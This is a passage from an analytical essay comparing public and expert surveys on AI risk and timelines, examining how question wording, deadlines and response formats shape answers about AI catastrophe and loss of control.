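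The public was also more likely than experts to expect that AI would learn to think independently. Forty per cent of the public thought this would happen within 20 years, while 48 per cent of experts called it unlikely. These predictions fit the German pattern, in which the public more readily imagined AI as an independent actor.

The balance of men and women in the expert sample doesn't explain why Pew Research Center found experts more optimistic about AI in general than the public. Male experts were much more optimistic than female experts, which could make a mostly male field look more optimistic than the public. But experts were also more optimistic than members of the public of the same sex. Among men, 63% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of the public. Among women, 36% of experts and 12% of the public did.

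The most dramatic figure comes from October 2025, when Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely various predictions were to come true "at some point in the future". Fifty-three per cent thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, including 20% who thought it very likely. Sixty-three per cent thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. For comparison, the median AI researcher in 2023 gave an extinction-level outcome a 5% chance.

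That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the same people gave answers that are hard to reconcile. Sixty-one per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, but 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced to control, so at least 24% called both likely. Similarly, 53% thought AI would probably destroy humanity, but only 47% said its effect on humanity would be mostly negative, so at least 6% predicted destruction without calling the effect mostly negative. These answers suggest that many people called an outcome "likely" without meaning that its probability was above one-half.

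The question's format may have encouraged such answers. It had no "not sure" option, though 13% had chosen that option when asked about AI's effect on humanity. Between 53% and 64% of respondents agreed with each of the five predictions about AI, both hopeful and frightening, as one would expect if many people tended to agree with whatever prediction they read. The Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* contains a clearer sign of this tendency. Asked in separate questions whether they supported or opposed government regulation to slow AI, 71% of Americans said they supported it and 37% said they opposed it, which adds up to 108%.

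### Worry, likelihood and timing

Of these results, only those about the arrival of AI give dates. Pew's question had a 20-year deadline, but "major harm to humans" could mean mass unemployment or a few deadly accidents. The Yahoo/YouGov question was about an unmistakable catastrophe but had no deadline. The German study specified both a catastrophe and a deadline, but measured likelihood on a scale that can't be converted into probabilities.

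One group can see more danger than another and still expect it later. Suppose Marta gives catastrophe a 2% chance by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2100, while Henrik gives it 3% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Marta sees four times as much danger over the century, and she is more likely to tell a pollster that AI could destroy humanity. But Henrik sees more danger before 2050. Most of the recent polls couldn't measure this difference in timing.

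The best evidence on dates comes from Zhang and Dafoe and from Walsh, who surveyed people in 2018 or earlier. The public then knew AI mainly from films, news stories and voice assistants. Many people had their first long conversation with a machine after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and experts have also moved their predicted dates earlier since the surveys. Any gap between the public and experts in 2018 may since have grown, shrunk or reversed.

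In 2023, the Sentience Institute asked a nationally representative sample of Americans how soon various kinds of AI would arrive. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. *Public opinion on AI safety*, the institute's companion summary, also reports a median of five years for sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI in 2032, and the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047.

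These dates fit the case well, but the institute did not define any of the terms, so some respondents were probably guessing what they meant. The public put AGI and human-level AI three years apart, though experts usually treat them as much the same thing. The public also expected superintelligence to arrive at the same time as human-level AI, although superintelligence normally means something far beyond human ability.

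People seem to distinguish between AI milestones when they know what the terms mean. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) described "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI to 2,000 American adults before asking when each would exist. They expected superhuman AI much later than expert-level AI. The description of superhuman AI included the view of many researchers that the step between the two could take months or weeks, but few respondents agreed. The poll did not include experts, so it can't show which group expects either milestone first. It does show that the public's timelines since ChatGPT's release are not uniformly short.

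Experts are more worried than the public about some effects of AI. Researchers at Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked the public and a group of technology experts how AI would affect different parts of life by 2040. Experts were more likely than the public to expect mostly negative effects on wealth inequality (70% against 37%), elections (67% against 51%) and basic human rights (54% against 41%). The public was more worried about jobs. The experts were not a scientific sample, so the exact figures matter little, but like the German results, they show that experts can be more pessimistic than the public when the harm comes from how people use AI.

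### How defenders of the case can reply

The objections to the Yahoo/YouGov poll are strong, but they are weaker against the comparisons that included experts. If members of the public tended to agree with any prediction, they should have rated nearly everything as more likely than experts did. In the Pew surveys, only 17% of the public thought AI was very likely to make people more productive, compared with 74% of experts. In the German study, the public gave lower ratings than experts on average. A habit of agreeing can't easily explain why the public was more doubtful than experts about most predictions but less doubtful about loss of control.

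A general dislike of AI might explain the gap between the public and experts. People who dislike a technology may expect its bad effects and doubt its good ones, so the surveys might be measuring mood. Brauner and colleagues' data support this objection less than one might expect. Across the 71 statements, the public's ratings of how likely a development was had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much they would welcome it. The correlation among experts was 0.27, so they were somewhat more inclined to expect what they wanted. One could therefore argue that experts' hopes contribute to the gap as much as the public's fears do. However, both correlations depend on which statements were included, and Brauner and colleagues warn that quick ratings of imaginary scenarios capture feelings more than careful judgement.

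Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what present-day AI can and can't do, and high scorers were more worried than low scorers, which suggests that ignorance, another common explanation for public fear, isn't the cause. Seventy-nine per cent of high scorers considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But people who worked in technology, used AI often or described themselves as knowledgeable had views closer to those of low scorers. Working with AI may make people less worried, or people who aren't worried may be more likely to work with it. Either would produce a gap between experts and the public even if the public didn't lack knowledge.

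Nobody has shown when the public expects a catastrophe, but the German statements had a ten-year deadline, and the public rated both loss of control and the destruction of humanity as more likely within it than experts did. Defenders of the case can argue that people who consider an event more likely within ten years expect more danger in the near term, even if they can't give a date. This is the most direct support for the case, though it rests on ratings from about 25 experts for each statement.

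### A survey that could settle the question

To compare expectations properly, researchers would need to survey random samples of the public and of AI experts at the same time. Both groups would read the same definition of AI catastrophe and then estimate its chance of happening by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

Half of each group should answer in percentages and half in odds, because a person who has no idea may write "50%" in a percentage box without meaning that the event is as likely as not. The survey should also ask for the date of HLMI, using the definition AI researchers already know, so the team could check whether people who expect capable AI sooner also expect catastrophe sooner. A "don't know" option would keep people with no opinion from inflating the results.

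The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey comes closest to this design, though neither its experts nor its public members are a random sample.

The probabilities for 2030 and 2050 would matter most. If the public gave higher figures than experts for both years, in both percentages and odds, the case would be hard to dispute. If the public's figures were higher only for 2100, the public would expect more danger than experts do, but not sooner. If the public's figures were higher in percentages but not in odds, the most likely cause would be the format of the question.

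## The case that experts expect more from AI, and sooner, than the public does

In its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and members of the US public the same questions, with the same definitions and deadlines. On most questions, the public expects less from AI than experts do, or expects it later.

The table gives median answers from three rounds. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's May–June 2026 and April–May 2026 rounds. The last two come from a late 2025 round, which the institute describes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

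| Median answer | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion | 35% | 62% | 70% |
| Year in which AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres at the end of 2030 (36 gigawatts in 2024) | 83 GW | 92 GW | 86 GW |
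| Year by which three companies with five or fewer staff are each worth $10 billion | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |

The question about tiny companies is an exception, since the public gave the earliest date, though only by a year or two. The gaps on disasters and software are much larger.

### A lower chance of disaster

The typical expert thinks AI will probably cause a disaster of this size by 2050, while the typical member of the public thinks it probably won't. Experts' answers also imply that they expect it sooner. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such a disaster would come by 2035 if it came at all. By this rough measure, superforecasters see about a 35% chance of one by 2035, the same chance the public gave for 2050. The chance for experts is 31% by 2035 and would pass the public's figure a year or two later.

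The forecasters were mostly thinking of errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and of cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people using AI as a weapon. None of these requires AI to turn against humanity. In the German survey, too, experts thought criminal misuse of AI more likely than the public did, while the public gave higher ratings to AI escaping control. Experts may find it easier to imagine how a badly tested program could shut down a power grid.

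These answers are hard to reconcile with the Yahoo/YouGov poll, in which 53% of Americans thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Anything that destroyed humanity would kill more than 50 people, so someone who expects AI to do so by 2050 should put the chance of the smaller disaster above one-half. Some of the poll's respondents may have been thinking of the distant future. LEAP respondents also had a precise definition and background information, which are good reasons to give their answers more weight than a quick choice between "likely" and "unlikely".

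### Later dates for capable AI

The software question uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best AI system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with an 80% success rate.

The three groups nearly agreed about the rest of that year. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, compared with 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The public therefore expected the figure to double in about eight months. Going from three hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half further doublings:

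log₂(8 / 3) ≈ 1.4

Yet the public's median date for eight-hour tasks was 2037, which implies more than seven years for each doubling. The experts' answers imply a doubling about every three years after 2026, and the superforecasters' about every 15 months. All three groups expected progress to slow, the public by far the most.

Few people are likely to hold that view on reflection. Respondents probably answered the two questions separately, and the answer of 2037 may reflect a feeling that a full day's work is a lot for a machine. It is still evidence that the public expects capable AI later than experts do, but the exact length of the gap is not very reliable. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also counts the public among those who most underestimated AI's progress over the previous 18 months.

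The public also gave lower forecasts than experts in LEAP's first rounds, in 2025. Murphy and colleagues asked how AI would score by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The median expert said 75%, and the median member of the public said 50%. Experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and the public expected 10%.

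Respondents also rated AI's expected impact by 2040 against that of earlier technologies, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In 2025, experts gave a 32% chance to levels 9 and 10, which correspond roughly to transformative AI, and the public gave 22%. In spring 2026, among people who had also answered the year before, the average expected level was 8.06 for experts (about the level of electricity), 7.89 for superforecasters and 7.25 for the public (closer to credit cards).

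The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the spring round gives AGI dates for experts (2050) and superforecasters (2047) but none for the public. The scale is the best substitute because it also measures very large effects by a fixed year. It is an imperfect substitute, since AI could match human professionals and still spread slowly.

Differences between medians can make two groups look further apart than they are. Murphy and colleagues compared randomly chosen pairs of one expert and one member of the public, using questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. The expert predicted faster progress 16% more often than the 50% expected by chance, or in about 58% of pairs, while the member of the public did so in the other 42%.

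### Smaller effects, but worse ones

LEAP's public respondents expect smaller effects from AI than experts do, but they are more pessimistic about those effects. In spring 2026, 42% of the public thought AI would have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

The public was also less hopeful about AI's effect on people's abilities. Among experts, 73% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public. On making difficult decisions, 58% of experts expected improvement, while the public was split almost evenly between improvement (37%) and decline (39%). The two groups agreed only on personal relationships. About two-thirds of each expected AI to make people worse at forming them, compared with 51% of superforecasters.

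This combination explains how the polls described earlier and LEAP can both be accurate about the public. Suppose that Marta, the shop manager, thinks AI in 2040 will be an irritating customer-service tool that puts her niece out of work and makes schoolchildren lazy. Henrik, the AI researcher, thinks it will cure several diseases and run much of the economy, and that it has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Marta will tell a pollster that AI's effects will be mostly bad, and Henrik will say mostly good. But Henrik expects far more from AI than Marta does, including far more danger of a catastrophe.

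Researchers therefore can't tell which group expects more danger by asking only whether AI will be good or bad, or only how powerful it will be. The disaster question is a better measure because it describes a bad outcome of a definite size, and the experts gave a higher figure than the public did.

### A random sample of Swedes

A Swedish survey avoids LEAP's reliance on people who had already taken part in long forecasting studies. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults between June and October 2024. People could answer online, and those who hadn't responded after several reminders were posted a paper copy. In all, 1,026 people (25.4%) replied.

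The team asked whether AI would lead to each of six developments. Respondents who expected a development then chose a period for it, from less than a year to over 20 years. The published table gives the share of respondents who chose each period, with "will not" answers counted as "never". Adding up the shares from the earliest period to the latest produces a cumulative curve for each development.

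| Share of Swedes who expect AI to bring… | Within 5 years | Within 10 | Within 15 | Within 20 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 22.1% | 57.3% | 72.5% | 78.5% | 82.6% |
| A very large rise in unemployment | 9.0% | 27.8% | 35.7% | 38.8% | 40.9% |
| A very large deterioration of democracy | 12.9% | 27.8% | 34.7% | 37.3% | 38.7% |
| A very large improvement in living standards | 6.5% | 20.2% | 32.0% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
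| Superintelligent machines that humans can't control | 3.1% | 9.5% | 17.1% | 23.2% | 33.9% |
| Machines that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 4.8% | 13.1% | 19.8% | 22.9% | 28.4% |

Only medical breakthroughs had majority support. Among respondents, 66% said that uncontrollable superintelligence would never come, and 72% said the same of machines that can do every job. Fewer than one in ten expected uncontrollable superintelligence by 2034.

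People who did expect harm expected the more familiar kinds sooner. Of those who thought AI would badly damage democracy, 72% expected it within ten years, while only 28% of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence thought it would come that soon.

The Swedish result differs sharply from that of the German survey, in which the public's average rating leaned towards AI escaping human control within ten years. The Swedish question was more demanding, since it asked about machines that were superintelligent as well as uncontrollable. It also required a choice between "will" and "will not", whereas Germans could express vague unease by ticking the fourth point on a six-point scale. Even so, the Swedish answers hardly suggest that the public expects to lose control soon.

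The dates look much earlier when only people who expect the event are counted. Among the third of Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, half expected it within about 15 years. Among the 28% who thought machines would do every job, half expected this within 11 or 12 years, or by around 2036. That date is earlier than the AI researchers' 2047 for HLMI, but it leaves out nearly three-quarters of the public.

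Fors Connolly and colleagues also grouped respondents by their pattern of answers, leaving out the question about jobs. The largest group, 47% of the sample, was optimistic. Nearly all of its members expected medical breakthroughs, 60% expected better living standards, and 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. A second group, 42% of the sample, was ambivalent. Most of its members also expected medical breakthroughs, but about 70% expected mass unemployment and damage to democracy, and 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. The remaining 11% were sceptics who expected little from AI, good or bad. The ambivalent group therefore made up around four-fifths of the respondents who expected uncontrollable superintelligence.

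Education was the strongest predictor of which group a person belonged to. Respondents with some post-secondary education had 2.56 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, compared with everyone else. People who rated their knowledge of AI as good or very good had 2.78 times the odds. Men were somewhat more likely than women to be ambivalent rather than optimistic.

People who feel they know about AI expect more from it, which fits the claim that experts expect more than the public. But among those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, people with more self-rated knowledge gave slightly later dates (a correlation of 0.14), and older people gave slightly earlier ones (−0.19). Self-rated knowledge explains only about 2% of the variation in those dates, so this is weak evidence against the case, but it doesn't support the idea that knowing more makes people expect loss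 of control sooner.

### How far the Swedish results can be trusted

Low response rates matter when the people who reply differ from those who don't. People interested in AI were probably more likely to finish a survey about it, and they may expect more or less from it than other people do. For a majority of the whole sample to expect uncontrollable superintelligence, about 55% of the people who didn't reply would have to expect it, compared with 34% of those who replied. That difference is possible but very large. The share who expect it within ten years could more easily be wrong by several points.

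The word "never" is a bigger difficulty, because the question had no "don't know" option and people who were unsure had to guess or skip it. Even someone who thought uncontrollable superintelligence was 40% likely could reasonably have ticked "will not", so a person recorded as "never" may still see more danger than the typical expert does. A slightly larger share of respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines to match people at every job, which is odd.

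Fors Connolly and colleagues surveyed no experts, so any comparison with experts depends on which expert forecast is used. They point out that their question about jobs resembles the one on full automation of labour, which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of happening only by 2116. The Swedes look about as cautious as the researchers when compared with that forecast, but much more cautious when compared with the researchers' 2047 forecast for HLMI. The survey is good evidence that a large majority of one European public does not expect uncontrollable AI soon, but weaker evidence that experts do expect it soon.

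Sweden may not be typical, either. Fors Connolly and colleagues chose it partly because Swedes take up new technologies earlier than most Europeans. People elsewhere could be more alarmed about AI if familiarity has a calming effect, or even more sceptical if familiarity leads people to expect more from it.

### Agreement about 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study of the American economy, suggests that the public and experts disagree less about AI's near future than LEAP's widest gaps imply. It compared academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public.

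They described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, it handles half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it handles almost all of those that would take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counted only if an AI system could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a human worker does today, whether or not companies had adopted the system.

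Karger and colleagues asked each person for their own probability of each scenario, which avoids the flaw in LEAP's scenario question. The forum user titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents probably also misread that question.

The median respondent in each of the five groups expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. Economists, for instance, gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance on average. The median forecast for annual economic growth was 2.5% in every group, above the 2.0% that governments and private forecasters typically predict for the medium term. All five groups expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall only slightly, mainly because the population is ageing. Differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group.

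Supporters of this case can reply that economic growth is an imprecise measure of beliefs about AI. Growth also depends on trade, interest rates and the number of workers, and someone who expects astonishing technology may think companies will be slow to use it. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would exist. Two people could agree about how capable AI will be in 2030 and still disagree about how much harm it will have done by 2050.

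But the agreement on AI progress itself is harder to dismiss. Together with the nearly equal forecasts for software tasks at the end of 2026, it suggests that the public and experts have similar expectations for the next few years and disagree mainly about later years. If so, experts expect recent progress to continue for longer than the public does.

The study also shows limits to what experts expect from AI. Even if AI progresses rapidly, they forecast annual economic growth of only around 4% and a fall in labour force participation from 62% now to 55% in 2050. They attribute about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. These would be large changes, but the US economy grew that fast after the Second World War.

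The groups did differ on policy. Economists strongly favoured retraining workers for an economy with AI (72%), but only 14% supported a job guarantee and 37% a universal basic income. The general public supported both retraining and the broader measures. These preferences fit the LEAP public's views, since people who expect modest growth but fear that AI's effects will be bad might well want more protection. The groups may also differ just because economists tend to dislike job guarantees.

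### Whether the LEAP public is unusual

This case depends mostly on LEAP, whose public panel could overstate or understate the gap between the public and experts. People who have spent weeks on forecasting studies may have learned that dramatic events are rare, and so give lower probabilities than the general public would. Or they may have read more about AI than most people, in which case the true gap is even larger.

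The public may also have forecast less progress because they put less effort into the surveys. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each of the early surveys, compared with 44 for experts and 90 for superforecasters. Members of the public were paid $8 per survey, while experts received about $167. Murphy and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly. If carelessness were lowering the public's forecasts, the more accurate group should have expected more progress, as the experts did, but neither group consistently expected more than the other.

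That test doesn't rule out the possibility that the figures shown in the survey may influence the public more than the experts. LEAP shows respondents recent figures where they exist, and people who know little about a subject tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. For example, respondents saw that generative AI assisted with 2% of working hours before they forecast the figure for 2030. The public's forecast of 10% is closer to 2% than the experts' 18% is. Comparing reliable and unreliable forecasters wouldn't reveal this effect if both stayed close to the figure they saw. The Americans who gave far earlier dates for HLMI in 2018 had no such figure to start from.

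Anchoring of this kind would make the public's forecasts look slow wherever AI is improving quickly. It less obviously explains the answers about disasters, because respondents had to judge a probability and had no rising trend to underestimate.

### From fifty deaths to a catastrophe

The most serious weakness in this case is the size of the disaster. Experts who expect an event that kills 50 people mostly don't expect one that kills a tenth of humanity, which would be many millions of times larger. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

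Any AI catastrophe before 2050 would also kill at least 50 people, so nobody should think it more likely than the smaller disaster. If everyone follows that rule, the public's median for catastrophe by 2050 can't exceed 35%, its median for the smaller disaster. That limit is far above the experts' 5%, so it doesn't show which group thinks catastrophe is more likely. A public median of 0.5% would mean that experts also think the gravest harms are more likely than the public does, while a median of 15% would mean that the public expects fewer AI disasters than experts do but much deadlier ones.

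The Forecasting Research Institute asked the public the catastrophe question in the same round, but its summary gives only the experts' medians. Publishing the public's medians would do more than any new poll to show whether experts expect more catastrophes than the public does, as well as more disasters. If the public's medians were higher, the case would still hold for capable AI and ordinary accidents, but not for catastrophe.

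A survey of a random sample could also test for anchoring by hiding the recent figures from half of the respondents. If the public's later dates disappeared in that half, the gap would be due more to the background information than to people's expectations. Asking AI researchers the Swedish questions would be even cheaper, and would show whether experts who must choose between "will" and "will not" also mostly answer that uncontrollable superintelligence will never come.

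## The case that answers depend on the question more than on belief

In 2022, the typical member of a group of college graduates put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 2%. When researchers asked people from the same group in a different format, adding examples of rare events but no information about AI, the typical answer was 1 in 30 million.

Results like this support a third reading of the surveys. Many people may have no settled estimate of AI risk and work one out on the spot from cues in the question. If so, gaps between public and expert answers could depend as much on how researchers ask as on what people believe.

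### Two answers from the same people

The graduates were the public sample for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). When they answered in percentages, their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with one of the organisers, whose first thought was that the team could have skipped the experts and asked random people online.

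The team then surveyed the graduates again and gave them about ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). This time, the graduates had to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Graduates' median for extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
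| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

A government that weighed costs against benefits would reach very different conclusions depending on which answer it used. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1-in-30-million chance means about 270.

The follow-up made two changes at once, replacing percentages with odds and showing people very rare events. Either could have lowered the answers.

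Most percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% or 2%. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a New York Times journalist asked her for the chance that AI would cause extinction, she said she was optimistic and then gave a figure of about 15%.

But the graduates gave small numbers even when they answered in percentages. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.

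Asking for odds may itself also lower answers. Savadori (2025) studied the "1-in-X bias", people's tendency to feel that a chance of 1 in 50 is larger than an equal chance of 20 in 1,000. People also found it easier to picture a 1-in-X chance and to think of real examples. Someone who wants to convey a tiny risk might therefore choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. However, Savadori's participants judged chances they were given rather than producing their own. The study also compared two kinds of ratio, so it can't show how much of the 600,000-fold change came from dropping percentages.

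In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) studied how people judge an outcome after learning the separate probability of every route to it. Seeing those small probabilities leads people to rate the outcome as less likely. When the team reanalysed the original experiments, a small group who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect.

Something similar may have happened to the XPT graduates. When the researchers later removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. But a few such people couldn't have produced the original median of 1 in 30 million, because at least half of the respondents must have given a chance that small or smaller.

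Karger suggests that people who pick the lowest number could be very bad at judging small probabilities, or could just be signalling that they think the risk is very low. If they are signalling, 2% and 1 in 30 million might both mean "very unlikely", and the graduates' opinion would have hardly changed.

We have no good reason to think either format reveals people's true belief. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an end-of-scale effect that tends to make estimates of rare events too high. If someone's considered view is 0.1%, a careless answer can be many percentage points too high but at most a tenth of a point too low. This is a reason to distrust the 2% estimate, but it doesn't show that 1 in 30 million is correct.

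Examples of rare events can also raise estimates, as one did for Rodriguez during the interview. Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct answer of about 1 in 50,000.

### An experiment to separate the two changes

To find out which change mattered, researchers could randomly assign new respondents to four groups:

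| | No examples | Rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in percentages | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Answer in odds | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If answering in odds alone lowers people's estimates, groups 3 and 4 will both give far smaller chances than group 1. If seeing the examples alone lowers them, groups 2 and 4 will. If only group 4 differs, the drop requires both odds and examples. A fifth group could answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as coin flips and dice rolls, to test whether the rarity of the examples matters.

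Each person should answer only once. The XPT graduates had already given a percentage, and being asked again may have made them think their first answer was too high.

Researchers should also ask respondents to estimate some known probabilities, such as the chance of dying from a sting, to see which question format gives more accurate answers. In 2024, Karger's collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on this. Early results suggested that some formats produce more accurate forecasts of unlikely events, but the team had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people, and Karger didn't know whether the finding would hold up.

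### Experts' answers also change with the wording

AI researchers' predicted dates depend heavily on the question. They gave 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but 2116 for full automation of labour. The gap between the two dates exceeded 60 years in all three rounds of the survey (2016, 2022 and 2023), so a fluke in one sample can't explain it.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they offer several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents in the other group first had to think about particular occupations, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Some may also have imagined employers replacing workers, although the question asked only whether machines could do the work.

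The gap is far smaller for early dates. Researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037. The wording may therefore have mostly affected how long they expected it to take to automate the last and hardest jobs.

The choice between fixed-year and fixed-probability questions also had a large effect. Researchers who named a year for each probability gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040, 17 years ahead, while those who gave a probability for each year put the 50% point at 2057, 34 years ahead. A possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it eventually will, while asking about set years lets doubters give a low probability for each.

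This effect makes the early dates that the American public gave in 2018 harder to dismiss. Zhang and Dafoe asked the public only fixed-year questions, which lead researchers to give later dates, and compared the results with those of researchers who had answered in both formats. If the format affects the public the same way, the comparison understated the gap between the two groups. But respondents who had no idea might have written "50%" for 2028, which would have made the public's date look too early.

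Grace and colleagues also varied the wording of their questions about extremely bad outcomes.

| What AI researchers estimated in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause an extinction-level outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes an extinction-level outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9.0% |

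Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the median in the third row shouldn't be higher than in the first. Yet it was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. Each researcher saw only one of the first three questions, so nobody gave contradictory answers. But random groups of this size should hold similar beliefs, so the wording is the likely cause, and naming a mechanism may make a disaster easier to imagine.

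The last row is odd in the other direction. Its mean is the lowest of the four, but it should be at least as high as the first row's, because the question assumes that HLMI will exist and covers every extremely bad outcome. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and may have given less to the worst one because they also had to assign probabilities to the other four.

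These differences are small beside the graduates' 600,000-fold change, but the researchers were always answering in percentages.

### Whether experts would move as far as the graduates

Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training might keep their estimates from changing so much. They add that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, so examples of other rare events seem unlikely to lower their estimates radically.

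The point about training is reasonable, and other evidence supports it. Some forecasters in the tournament used the percentage format to put the risk of extinction from AI below one in a million, so they knew how to express a very small chance. But the link between thinking about AI risk and giving higher estimates is weaker support. People who have thought a lot about AI risk have probably read other people's percentages and may have learned which ones sound sensible. The tournament's organisers also showed participants earlier expert estimates where these existed, so the experts had numbers to stay close to.

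According to Karger, as of September 2024 the institute had not asked experts or superforecasters the odds question. The reply that experts would give more stable answers was therefore plausible but untested.

A much weaker effect would still matter. If asking for odds and giving examples of rare events lowered the AI specialists' median by a factor of 1,000, one six-hundredth of the effect on the graduates, their 3% chance of extinction would become about 1 in 33,000. Their answers would be far more stable than the public's, but newspapers would still describe their opinion very differently.

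### What changes between one poll and the next

Polls that use word scales avoid the problem of odds and percentages, but they differ in whether they set a deadline, whether they ask about worry or likelihood, and whether they let people decline to choose.

A 2023 YouGov poll shows how a deadline can change people's answers. Thirty-four per cent of respondents thought humanity was likely to go extinct within 100 years. When the question set no deadline, 44% thought AI was likely to end the human race, and 70% thought nuclear war was. These answers are consistent if people expect the end to come much later, but a headline based on the question without a deadline would sound far more urgent.

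Deadlines also affect answers when the question is only about AI. Among US adults in 2023, 9% considered extinction caused by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll two years later, which had no deadline, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Opinion may have changed between the polls, and the answer options differed, so the missing deadline probably explains only part of the gap.

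Questions about worry and questions about likelihood measure different things. In the same 2023 survey of US adults, 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life, yet more than half saw at least a slight chance of extinction by AI within 50 years. People can believe a disaster is possible but rarely think about it, or worry about plane crashes while knowing that they are rare.

The same problem affects expert surveys. For example, 73% of AI researchers thought that AI helping dangerous groups to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues point out that these researchers could have found it especially likely, especially disastrous or both.

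Answers also depend on whether people can avoid taking a side. In Pew's survey, nearly half of the American public called major harm from AI neither likely nor unlikely. If Pew had forced them to choose and they had split in the same proportions as everyone else, the survey would have shown two in three Americans expecting major harm instead of one in three, with no change in their beliefs.

Some answers carry little information however the question is worded. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a survey of 300 Americans about existential risk ("xrisk"). Some participants clearly hadn't taken all the questions seriously, and some contradicted themselves. The team concluded that its headline figure of 24% wasn't very meaningful.

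Researchers can isolate the effect of wording with a split-sample experiment, in which they randomly give each version of a question to part of a single sample. Comparisons between separate polls can't isolate it, because the polls also differ in their samples and dates. The AI researcher survey used a split-sample design, but the best-known polls of the public on AI catastrophe mostly can only be compared with one another.

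### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

People can also misreport answers because of how a question is worded. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented LEAP's 23% for rapid AI progress by 2030 as a probability, but the figure was respondents' prediction of a share of the panel's votes.

The forum user Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and titotal set out the argument in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Three different questions had become mixed up:

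- How likely is it that progress will be rapid?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
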